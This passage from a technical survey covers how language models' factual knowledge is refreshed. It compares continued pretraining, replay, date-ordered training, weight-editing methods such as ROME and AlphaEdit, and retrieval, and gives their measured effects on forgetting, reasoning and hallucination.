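The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on the same 6 billion tokens at a series of rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Macro-F1 on the news questions, averaged over both types and both sides of the cutoff, started at 0.46, peaked at 0.51 near 3 × 10⁻⁵ and fell to 0.45 at the highest rate. Average accuracy on the thirteen general tests barely changed at low rates, from 0.46 for the original model to 0.47 at 3 × 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.52 at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

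A developer could therefore use this text to update a model's facts with little effect on its general scores, or to raise its general scores while making its recall slightly worse. Both runs count as a refresh when judged by their data and method. They differ in a single setting, so someone who saw only the training text could not tell them apart.

It is less clear how much new skill the higher scores represent. Three tests account for the whole rise. SciQ (science exam questions) went from 0.43 to 0.86, BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.62 and ARC-Easy (the easier school science set) from 0.46 to 0.64. ARC-Challenge and MMLU did not change, and arithmetic fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Gemma's starting score on SciQ was also oddly low compared with the 0.92 and 0.96 of the other two models of about its size, so the training may mostly have repaired a weakness with certain kinds of question.

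The researchers note that the detailed comparison covers only Gemma, and their results for OLMo2-1B do not follow the same pattern. At a learning rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, close to Gemma's best, OLMo2-1B scored 0.44 on the news questions, below its starting point of 0.45, and its general average fell by a point. At 10⁻⁶ it reached 0.50 and kept its general average. A rate that refreshes one model can damage another of similar size, so a developer would have to test rates on each model.

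### Why other experiments found more forgetting

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on 114 monthly Common Crawl releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on another 110 or 330 billion split equally over the other 113 months. They then measured how well each version predicted unseen pages from every month, past and future. Models that trained only on new text forgot the older months significantly within a few years of releases. Gentler learning-rate schedules and penalties for moving far from the previous weights each reduced the forgetting somewhat, but neither prevented it.

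Replay was. In their scheme, a fraction α of each month's tokens comes from the current month, and every one of the t − 1 earlier months supplies an equal part of the remainder:

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

Here B is the month's training budget and α is the share spent on new text. With α = 1/2, half the training is always on new text. With α = 1/t, every month seen so far gets equal weight. This protects old text but leaves less than 1% of the budget for new text by the end of the series, and the models fell behind on current pages. Combined with a learning rate that declined over the years, α = 1/2 nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing.

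The best mixture varies by subject. Replay hurt performance on fast-changing material, such as answers on Stack Overflow (a forum for programmers) and the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It helped on mathematics and on NumPy, an older and more stable library. Some forgetting is useful when the old text describes functions that no longer exist.

Öncel and colleagues argue that catastrophic forgetting is limited to experiments where the new data has nothing in common with the old, and that real web crawls overlap so much that every refresh replays some of the old data. This overlap probably explains much of their result. It cannot fully explain why their result differs from that of *TiC-LM*, because Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, so pages that reappeared in later crawls stayed in their data.

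Refreshes also differ in the length of time they cover. A crawl from 2025 revisits many pages from 2023, but presumably far fewer from 2013. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the text of web crawls changes steadily over the years in length, vocabulary and subject, and that models predict text worse the further it is from their training period. Predicting later text is harder than predicting earlier text, which is consistent with a short refresh doing little harm to performance on older material.

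The amount of new training differs even more. The models in *TiC-LM* trained on at least as many tokens after their first month as during it, whereas 6 billion tokens is at most 0.3% of what the six open models had already trained on. The measurements also differ, and the probability a model gives to the words of an old page can fall well before the model starts getting true/false questions wrong.

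Text without any overlap does cause harm, even in tiny amounts. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented events for 2030 to 2035, such as a World Cup and a typhoon that causes floods, and checked that they were consistent with one another. No model can have read about these fictional events. The team had GPT-4.1 write news articles and practice questions about 542 of these facts, then trained three instruction-following models with 4 to 8 billion weights on this material. The training combined next-word prediction on the articles with training to prefer good answers to bad ones, so it goes beyond continued pretraining.

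After training on the invented events alone, all three models scored 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 5.8 to 10.6 points lower on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When general examples unrelated to the events made up half of the training data, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank to between 0.7 and 3.6 points. On IFBench, one model ended above its starting score and the others about two points below theirs. The largest remaining losses on MMLU-Pro were in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, which the news-style training text hardly covered. With this mix, the models correctly answered 65% to 79% of questions about the new events. They were weakest on exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed.

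Training on 542 facts and little else damaged general ability more than training on 6 billion tokens of varied web pages. Because training only on facts tends to erode other abilities, a developer who wants only the facts to change has reason to train on much more than the facts. But broad text also contains explanations, worked examples and program code, any of which might teach a skill, and the filter that Öncel and colleagues used selects pages for their teaching value. Data broad enough to protect a model's other abilities may therefore also improve them.

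### Learning the years in order

Developers normally shuffle their training text, which mixes text from different years. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, instead trained a model with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of web crawls in date order, from 2018 to 2025. They compared it with a model trained on the same amount of shuffled text from 2020 to 2024. To test knowledge of dated facts, they used Wikidata, a public database, to write about 7,000 questions about things that change often, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year.

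The model trained in date order knew recent facts better and was more precise about which year they belonged to. The model trained on shuffled text did best on older years, perhaps because the web repeats older facts more often. On general tests of language and knowledge, the ordered model trailed for much of the training, caught up in the last third and finished level. Training in date order is in effect a very large rolling refresh from scratch, with no deliberate replay of old text. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two models did not cover the same years.

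Throughout that run, the ordered model's general score rose almost linearly. Each year added about 315 billion tokens and improved the model's general ability as well as its knowledge. Öncel's models changed little in average ability because they had already been trained on trillions of tokens and the refresh added only a few billion. Whether a refresh changes general skills seems to depend heavily on its size relative to earlier training.

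Date order can also cause forgetting. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) generated biographies of 25,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and an employer's city. Some of these details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained models of 110 to 682 million weights on these records alone, in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order became specialists that could recall the latest records but quickly lost the earlier ones. Within any short stretch of ordered records, a person's employer rarely changes, so a model can predict it without using the year. Shuffling puts records with conflicting employers close together, so the model has to use the date. Web crawls contain old pages in every batch, which may be why Fabre's ordered model kept its ability to link facts to dates.

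The specialists were easier to update. Zhao and Zhu changed one fact at a time, for instance a person's employer from Google to PepsiCo, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one. Specialists needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. The number of steps roughly follows

N = D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁)

where D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖g₀‖₁ is the total size of the first adjustment that training calls for, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. For the largest models trained without dates, the specialist's gap was 1.10 times the shuffled model's and its first adjustment 2.40 times as large. The formula predicts 1.10 / 2.40 = 46% as many steps, and the specialist needed 42%. It does less well for the smallest models with dated records, where it predicts 51% and the specialist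 needed 73%.

Models trained with the distant past shuffled and only the recent years in order remembered both periods and needed 16% to 44% fewer steps per update than models trained on fully shuffled text. In Gemma-2-9B, a released Google model, a short stage of continued pretraining with this mixture raised accuracy on current facts in the training records from 42% to 98%. Later corrections then took fewer steps than in the original model. When the same records were shuffled, later corrections became harder than in the original model.

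### Repeated refreshes and finished assistants

Keeping a model current would take many refreshes. Öncel and colleagues tested three in a row on Llama-3.2-3B, training it on text from the first half of 2024, then the second half, then the first half of 2025. Macro-F1 on events from before the cutoff started at 0.536, rose to 0.552 after one round and finished at 0.535. On the most recent six months, the model scored 0.589, almost the same as the 0.591 from training on everything at once. Three rounds on one small model is a short series, though, and in *TiC-LM* the damage appeared only after years of monthly updates.

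The team also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. With enough extra weights, LoRA came close to full continued pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B's score on events after its cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.534, compared with 0.540 for full training. LoRA saved memory but no time. It also keeps the original model intact, so the developer can remove a refresh if a later test shows an unwanted change.

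All six models were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. To test whether the new knowledge survives that training, the researchers put refreshed and original versions of two models through the same post-training, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After the first stage, the refreshed OLMo2-7B answered 53% of the news questions correctly, compared with 48% for the original. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best refreshed version scored 54% and the original 51%, while other refreshed versions gained only a point. The second stage changed accuracy little, raising it slightly for OLMo2-7B and lowering it slightly for some versions of Llama.

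Their recommended recipe applies continued pretraining before post-training. A company that followed it would refresh its base model and then repeat the post-training, which sets behaviour and teaches skills, so users would get the effects of both. The order can also be reversed, as when Zheng and colleagues updated models that were already assistants, but they too had to add general post-training examples to prevent losses.

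### Small models and easy tests

The largest model in these comparisons has nine billion weights, and earlier evidence on the effect of size conflicts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a finding that, among models of 1 to 7 billion weights, larger ones forgot more during repeated fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Öncel and colleagues cite Yıldız and colleagues (2025), who found that the smallest models, up to about 3 billion weights, both learned and forgot the most. It is not safe to assume that either pattern holds for commercial models. Öncel and colleagues trained only on English text.

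The tests are easy compared with what people now ask of models. Most of Öncel's thirteen tests are multiple-choice, and some leave little room to improve, with OLMo2-7B starting at 0.97 on SciQ. None requires a long chain of reasoning, a working program or a multi-step task with tools. Basic arithmetic comes closest to a test of method, and OLMo2-7B lost four points on it. A refresh could raise or lower performance on long tasks without changing these scores, because a small change in the error rate per step adds up over hundreds of steps.

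The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model from Nvidia, and lists weaker reasoning as one form of forgetting that such training can cause. To preserve the model's abilities, the developers had the unmodified version write out answers and chains of reasoning, then mixed these into the new training data along with part of the model's original post-training data.

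## Where facts are stored, and what editing them does to reasoning

Continued pretraining can damage a model's skills as well as its factual knowledge. Knowledge editing assumes that a model stores each fact in a small set of weights that researchers can find. If so, a developer could rewrite the weights that hold an outdated fact without affecting the model's skills.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

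Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. Such a model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer's attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and its feed-forward module adds an output computed from that token's vector alone.

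Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a model's vectors carry a fact. It first runs the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model normally completes with "Seattle", and records every vector. It then runs the sentence again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model fail to complete it correctly. A third run keeps the noise but restores one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which vectors carry the fact.

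Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that came from the feed-forward modules, which recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the result to where the model needs it. In this picture, a feed-forward module works as a memory. Its weight matrix W maps a key vector k for the subject to a value v = Wk, which contains facts about that subject. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. That would make editing easier, but it also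 weakens the idea that each fact is stored in its own location.

### Rewriting one fact

The team's editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in a single middle layer so that a chosen key returns a new value. Suppose the aim is to make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the name "Space Needle", runs the model on each and averages the resulting keys to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

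Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the module's current output. The matrix C = KKᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly other keys use each direction in key space. The update uses C to concentrate the change in directions that other subjects rarely use.

In a toy example, keys and values have two numbers each. W leaves every key unchanged, so the Space Needle's key (1, 1) returns the value (1, 1), and the edit should change that value to (1, 3.5). Other subjects' keys use the first number much more than the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the divisor is 1.25, and Λ = (0, 2.5) / 1.25 = (0, 2). The update adds 0.5 and 2 to the bottom row of W, and the Space Needle's key now returns (1, 3.5). Another subject with the key (1, 0)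 used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1, 0.5). If the formula ignored C, that subject's value would have moved by 1.25 instead of 0.5. ROME reduces the interference with other facts but doesn't remove it.

ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the weight matrix W, meaning that every row it adds is a multiple of a single row. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this regularity may help identify edited layers.

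To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model could not have learned from its training text. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on nearly every edit and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. They also tested neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is still right, such as other places in Seattle. The model gave the true answer the higher probability for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded just as often on the edited statements but lowered the score on neighbours to 40.4%.

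After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim nobody had inserted. The researchers who developed ROME acknowledge that edited models make up plausible new facts in this way. They also found that edits work in only one direction, so a model that learns which city the Space Needle is in does not also learn that the city's landmark is the Space Needle. They designed ROME to edit one fact at a time for studying how models store facts, not for updating models at scale.

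### Many facts, and an attempt to protect the rest

MEMIT, a successor by some of the same researchers, spreads its changes over several layers and writes many facts at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, describe its aim as finding the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts. K₀ and V₀ are the same for the knowledge to be preserved, which researchers usually estimate from 100,000 statements taken from Wikipedia. The solution is

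Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is a compromise, because a change that fits the new facts better will usually disturb the old ones more.

AlphaEdit tries to avoid the compromise. It computes a matrix P that keeps only the directions the preserved keys do not use (their null space) and applies ΔP instead of Δ. Since PK₀ = 0, we have (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the preserved keys return the same values whatever Δ is. In the toy example, suppose every preserved key has a zero in second place. AlphaEdit could then change only the second column of W. Adding 2.5 to the bottom entry of that column would give the Space Needle its new value of (1, 3.5), and the subject with the key (1, 0) would keep its old value.

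Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled statements. The mathematics does not address reasoning, so experiments are needed to show whether skills survive.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits and MEMIT on 65.7%. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge and favoured neither answer would score about 50%, so MEMIT came close to failing. The score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% under AlphaEdit, so AlphaEdit did not fully protect them. Its advantage over MEMIT was much smaller on GPT-J, an older open model, where AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of edits and MEMIT on 98.6%.

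### Consequences that edits do not reach

Changing one fact changes others that depend on it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay for tickets in euros. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call these consequences the ripple effects of an edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited models could use a new fact when a question involved another name for the subject, a reversed relation or a further step of reasoning. The models wrote out their answers, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether they were right. It agreed with human judges on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

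After a single edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the edited question correctly 80% of the time with ROME, 79% with MEMIT and 83% with AlphaEdit. It answered questions that depended on the new fact correctly only 9%, 13% and 10% of the time. Because there was only one edit, the failure doesn't come from edits accumulating. The edited model has learned a new answer to a question, but it mostly doesn't know the fact as Calderon and colleagues define knowing, which includes answering questions asked in reverse.

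Editing causes a further problem in models that reason at length before answering. Ren and colleagues examined individual answers from an edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to reason by imitating a larger model. An edit could steer the next token to the new answer while the model's reasoning led it back to the old fact. In other cases, the model made up an explanation to keep its reasoning coherent, or stopped attending to the question.

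News mostly consists of events, which involve several facts at once. To apply editing to events, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o break each one into statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Their instructions use the example of a report that Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen as its chief executive. The example answer contains one statement about the founding and one about the chief executive, but leaves out Bergen. After a full sequence of such edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 7% to 14% on questions about the events and fell from 57% to 20% on unrelated questions.

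### What happens as edits accumulate

Most early tests restored the original weights after each edit. A refresh would have to keep every edit, and results from 2024 onwards show that accumulated edits cause much more damage. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited models including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, usually one fact at a time, and tested them on general knowledge, everyday reasoning, school mathematics, reading comprehension and safety. With most editing methods, Llama2-7B kept its abilities for fewer than 20 edits, but with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, it kept them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models replied to every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models degraded more slowly under ROME, but size seemed to make no difference under MEMIT.

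Ren and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues (2024) and Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that edits that improve factual accuracy often weaken reasoning and question answering. In those studies, changing as little as 1% of a model's weights harmed unrelated tasks.

In the most direct test of reasoning, Ren and colleagues edited 10 or 100 facts into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and then gave the model five sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions.

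| Editing method | Average accuracy after 10 edits | Average accuracy after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |

RECT is a variant designed to limit side effects, and MEND uses a second network trained to predict the weight changes. RECT's score after 10 edits may be too low, because the published results list the same figure, 33.02%, for two different contests on which the unedited model scored 36% and 69%. The zeros after 100 edits are not in doubt, and they also appear on tests of science and general knowledge. But the experiment covers only one reasoning model and four methods, so "most methods" means three out of four.

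AlphaEdit left mathematics performance almost unchanged. Its largest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy fell from 28.8% to 24.8%. But after 100 edits, the same model gave the new answer to only 46% of the edited questions. It correctly answered only 8% of the questions that depended on the new facts, up from 4% before editing. Mathematics performance may have held up partly because the edits changed so little.

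Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, matched Fang and colleagues' main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the success rate on CounterFact had dropped to between 48% and 49% on all four models, about the level of guessing. By 10,000 it had recovered to 98% on GPT-J and 69% on Llama 3 8B but not on the other two models, and the researchers could not say whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes/no questions about short passages. GPT-J declined much less, but it started much lower.

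A plausible cause is that the unused directions run out. AlphaEdit computes them once, from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge, and each new batch of facts uses up some of them. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this kind of saturation but don't demonstrate it.

Editing facts can also change a model's behaviour. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Li, Liu and colleagues found some loss of safety after only dozens of edits with other methods, although some of their safety scores were higher at 100 edits. In both cases, the edits may not have changed the model's inclination to refuse, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will also fail a refusal test.

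### Why the results disagree

Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit preserved general abilities through 3,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that editing is safe for only a few dozen. The discrepancy is partly due to the editing method. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME's success rate on the edited questions fell to 43% after 20 edits and 2% after 50, while AlphaEdit's was still 74% after 1,000. AlphaEdit's projection makes a difference, so conclusions about editing based on ROME don't apply to AlphaEdit.

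The researchers also batch edits differently. Fang and colleagues wrote 100 facts in each update, so their 2,000 facts took twenty updates. Li, Liu and colleagues mostly changed the weights once per fact, which gives errors many more chances to build up. Suresh and Hariharan, who also used batches of 100, warn that another batch size might change the point at which AlphaEdit breaks down.

Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining gap. CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass without being able to generate either. Other tests use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer up to each token and asks only for the next one. A model that would never have begun the right answer can still get credit for later tokens. On ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, Fang and colleagues report 94% success for AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits to Llama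 3 8B. Ren and colleagues, who had models write their own answers, found 69% on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after making every edit in their version of ZsRE. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the high scores on probability-based tests but found that the edited models often generated incoherent text, though they could not rule out a fault in the published code.

Some differences in editing results come from the models. AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the feed-forward weights passes straight into the token's vector. Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output first, and Suresh and Hariharan think this is why AlphaEdit succeeded on only 45% of CounterFact edits there. AlphaEdit had almost no effect on Phi-3, which packs its weight matrices differently, and Ren and colleagues could not get it to work on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

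Results for MEND conflict. Li, Liu and colleagues' charts show that it preserves a model's abilities through many edits, but their text lists it among the methods that degrade them. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it had destroyed the model after ten edits. Both teams note that results depend on each method's settings, which may explain the conflict.

### Lost skills and gained skills

Almost all of the measured effects of editing are losses. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model's scores rose on some tests, from 68.7% to 69.5% on one mathematics contest and from 87.8% to 88.1% on a set of science questions, but changes this small could easily be chance. No substantial new ability appeared in any of these experiments.

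This is to be expected, because an edit is computed from a single short statement, without the explanations, worked examples and program code found in web pages. A developer who updated a model by editing would therefore be unlikely to teach it a new skill by accident.

Fang and colleagues suggest that their projection might one day also improve chosen abilities, such as mathematics and biochemistry, without harming the rest. Editing procedures currently avoid adding skills because of the edits developers choose to make, so an inspector would have to check the content of the edits as well as the technique.

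### Whether facts and reasoning sit apart in the weights

ROME's success in changing facts by editing the weights that causal tracing points to suggests that facts have a location, but it doesn't prove that the edited layer stored them. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the layer 15 peak in the traces. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing works.

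The failure on implied facts supports the same conclusion. If the model had one record of where the Space Needle is and used it whenever the location mattered, a successful edit should also change the answers about the country and the currency. Most of those answers stay wrong. It seems likely that models store overlapping versions of a fact, tied to different wordings and uses, and that editing changes only some of them. Ren and colleagues found that editing worked less well on their models trained to reason, and suggest that knowledge is even more spread out in such models.

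They also offer a theory of why small edits can do general damage. Take the vectors that n texts produce at one layer and find the directions in which they vary. Let σₖ measure the variation in direction k, so that a typical vector extends σₖ/√n in that direction. If an edit shifts a vector by cₖ in direction k, the shift relative to normal is

Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. A shift of a given size is therefore about 128 million times larger, relative to σ, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Ren and colleagues argue that later layers receive vectors unlike any in training and that the distortion grows with each edit.

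The evidence for this is mixed. As edits accumulated, larger distortions correlated with worse recall of the edited facts for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but not for AlphaEdit (−0.20, not significant). Ren and colleagues' measurements on the reasoning model also fit the theory poorly. After one edit, ROME and AlphaEdit produced the same average distortion in layer 10, with Rₖ above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions. But 100 edits with ROME reduced the model's mathematics score to zero, while 100 with AlphaEdit left it intact. The weakest directions may not matter much to what the model does, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that these directions carry anything important. They call the theory a hypothesis that others could still refute.

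The collapse of edited models is limited evidence about where reasoning is stored. Li, Liu and colleagues found that editing lowers all kinds of ability by roughly the same amount, but this doesn't show that facts and reasoning share weights, because a model that returns empty strings fails at both mathematics and history wherever they are stored. AlphaEdit's result on the reasoning model is more informative because the model still worked. Its answers to 46 of 100 edited questions matched the new facts, and its mathematics barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can change a few dozen isolated answers without changing reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that a developer can do the same with facts the model reasons with, because the model reasoned with very few of the new facts.

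### Keeping facts outside the weights

If facts are hard to change inside the weights, a developer can store the new ones elsewhere. Ren and colleagues tested two such systems alongside the editing methods. GRACE leaves the original weights fixed and stores edits in an added memory, which it uses when an input closely resembles a stored one. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a form of retrieval, keeps the new facts as ordinary text. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy after more than 1,000 updates from ZsRE.

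| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Questions that depend on the new fact | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% | 16.0% |

GRACE, whose memory depends on close matches, answered 60% of the edited questions but almost none of the reworded ones. SCR did better than every editing method on every measure, and it was the only method that made much use of the new facts in further reasoning. It did slightly better still on the reasoning model, with 90% on both edited and reworded questions after 100 updates. Its advantage makes sense because the model can use a fact in the prompt throughout its reasoning, and its weights stay unchanged.

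SCR still got more than half of the dependent questions wrong. Retrieved text can also mislead a model on unrelated questions. On a second set of facts, SCR lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on such questions from 29.7% to 11.6%, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two points. Like other retrieval systems, SCR slows every answer, while editing takes longer to update the model but doesn't slow its answers afterwards.

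Both systems add a memory to a model whose weights already store older facts, so the memory and the weights can contradict each other. A more thorough design would keep facts in a separate memory from the start of pretraining, so that the weights learned mainly how to use them. Such a model should have fewer outdated facts to override and would be a stronger test of whether facts and reasoning can be stored separately, but Ren and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one. A separate memory also wouldn't hold only facts unless someone checked its contents, because stored text can include written procedures, like those in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*.

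## When new facts change how a model behaves

Knowledge editing usually changes a model's answer to one question without changing how the model uses the fact. Training on text, by contrast, can also change answers unrelated to the new fact. Researchers have measured effects ranging from one word appearing in the wrong places to a model answering as though it were still the nineteenth century.

### One surprising word

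In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied an effect they call priming, in which a model learns a fact and then uses the fact's key word in unrelated answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts around twelve key words (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly ordered words. In one, vermilion is the colour people most often associate with joy.

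The team trained a model in 1,320 runs, each using a single text. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, while the model also trained on Wikipedia or ordinary instructions. After training on a text about joy and vermilion, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as a colour of sand and human skin.

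The priming score for a key word w is

S = average over j of P_after(w | Tⱼ) / P_before(w | Tⱼ)

where each Tⱼ is the opening of an unrelated sentence on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A score of 1 means that nothing changed. Because the score is a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but still hardly ever appears.

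Sun and colleagues found that the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the key word in its new context before training on the text. Priming was common when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above it. This held for Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. Priming was much weaker on other themes, so a colour word rarely appeared in answers to questions about jobs or countries. The link between low probability and priming was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data, which is an argument for retrieval.

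Two remedies reduced priming, although the researchers could not explain its mechanism. Rewriting the text so that intermediate explanations led up to the surprising word cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut it by 96% in PaLM-2. In both cases the model still learned the text.

News contains many words to which an older model would assign a low probability in context, such as the surname of an unexpected election winner, so a refresh probably causes some priming. The amount is hard to estimate because the experiments inserted at most two surprising texts at once, while a refresh contains millions of pages.

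### Wrong answers to old questions

New facts can also make a model worse at recalling old ones. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model produced more hallucinations (plausible but false statements) as the share of new facts in its fine-tuning data grew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which facts were new by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the facts about 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of the 2,000 and tested it on questions about the other 1,000. In the comparison runs, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as birth year, were about people not covered in the model's pretraining.

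Accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% when all the training questions were about familiar people to 25.2% when the birth-year questions were about unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on each of the other three attributes also fell by about half or more when its questions were about unfamiliar people. The test covered only people the model had already learned about, so the fine-tuning had damaged its ability to recall facts it had been taught. Accuracy on attributes whose training questions were still about familiar people fell by at most about three percentage points. On a separate, general set of questions about real people and places, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. A repeat of the experiment with real facts reduced accuracy by 37% of its original value on the affected type of question and by 7% on the general set. Larger models did no better, and in the experiment with invented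 people, one with 32 billion weights lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute and 10% on the general set.

Most of these runs used question-and-answer fine-tuning, whereas a refresh uses continued pretraining. Dang and colleagues also trained with the next-word objective on the same questions and answers, joined into a stream of text. The table gives accuracy on the affected attribute, averaged over the four attributes.

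| Training set-up | All training facts familiar | Facts for that attribute unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 16 texts per batch | 56% | 51% |
| 1 text per batch | 42% | 5% |
| Texts cut to 32 tokens | 49% | 10% |
| Ten times as much text | 72% | 9% |

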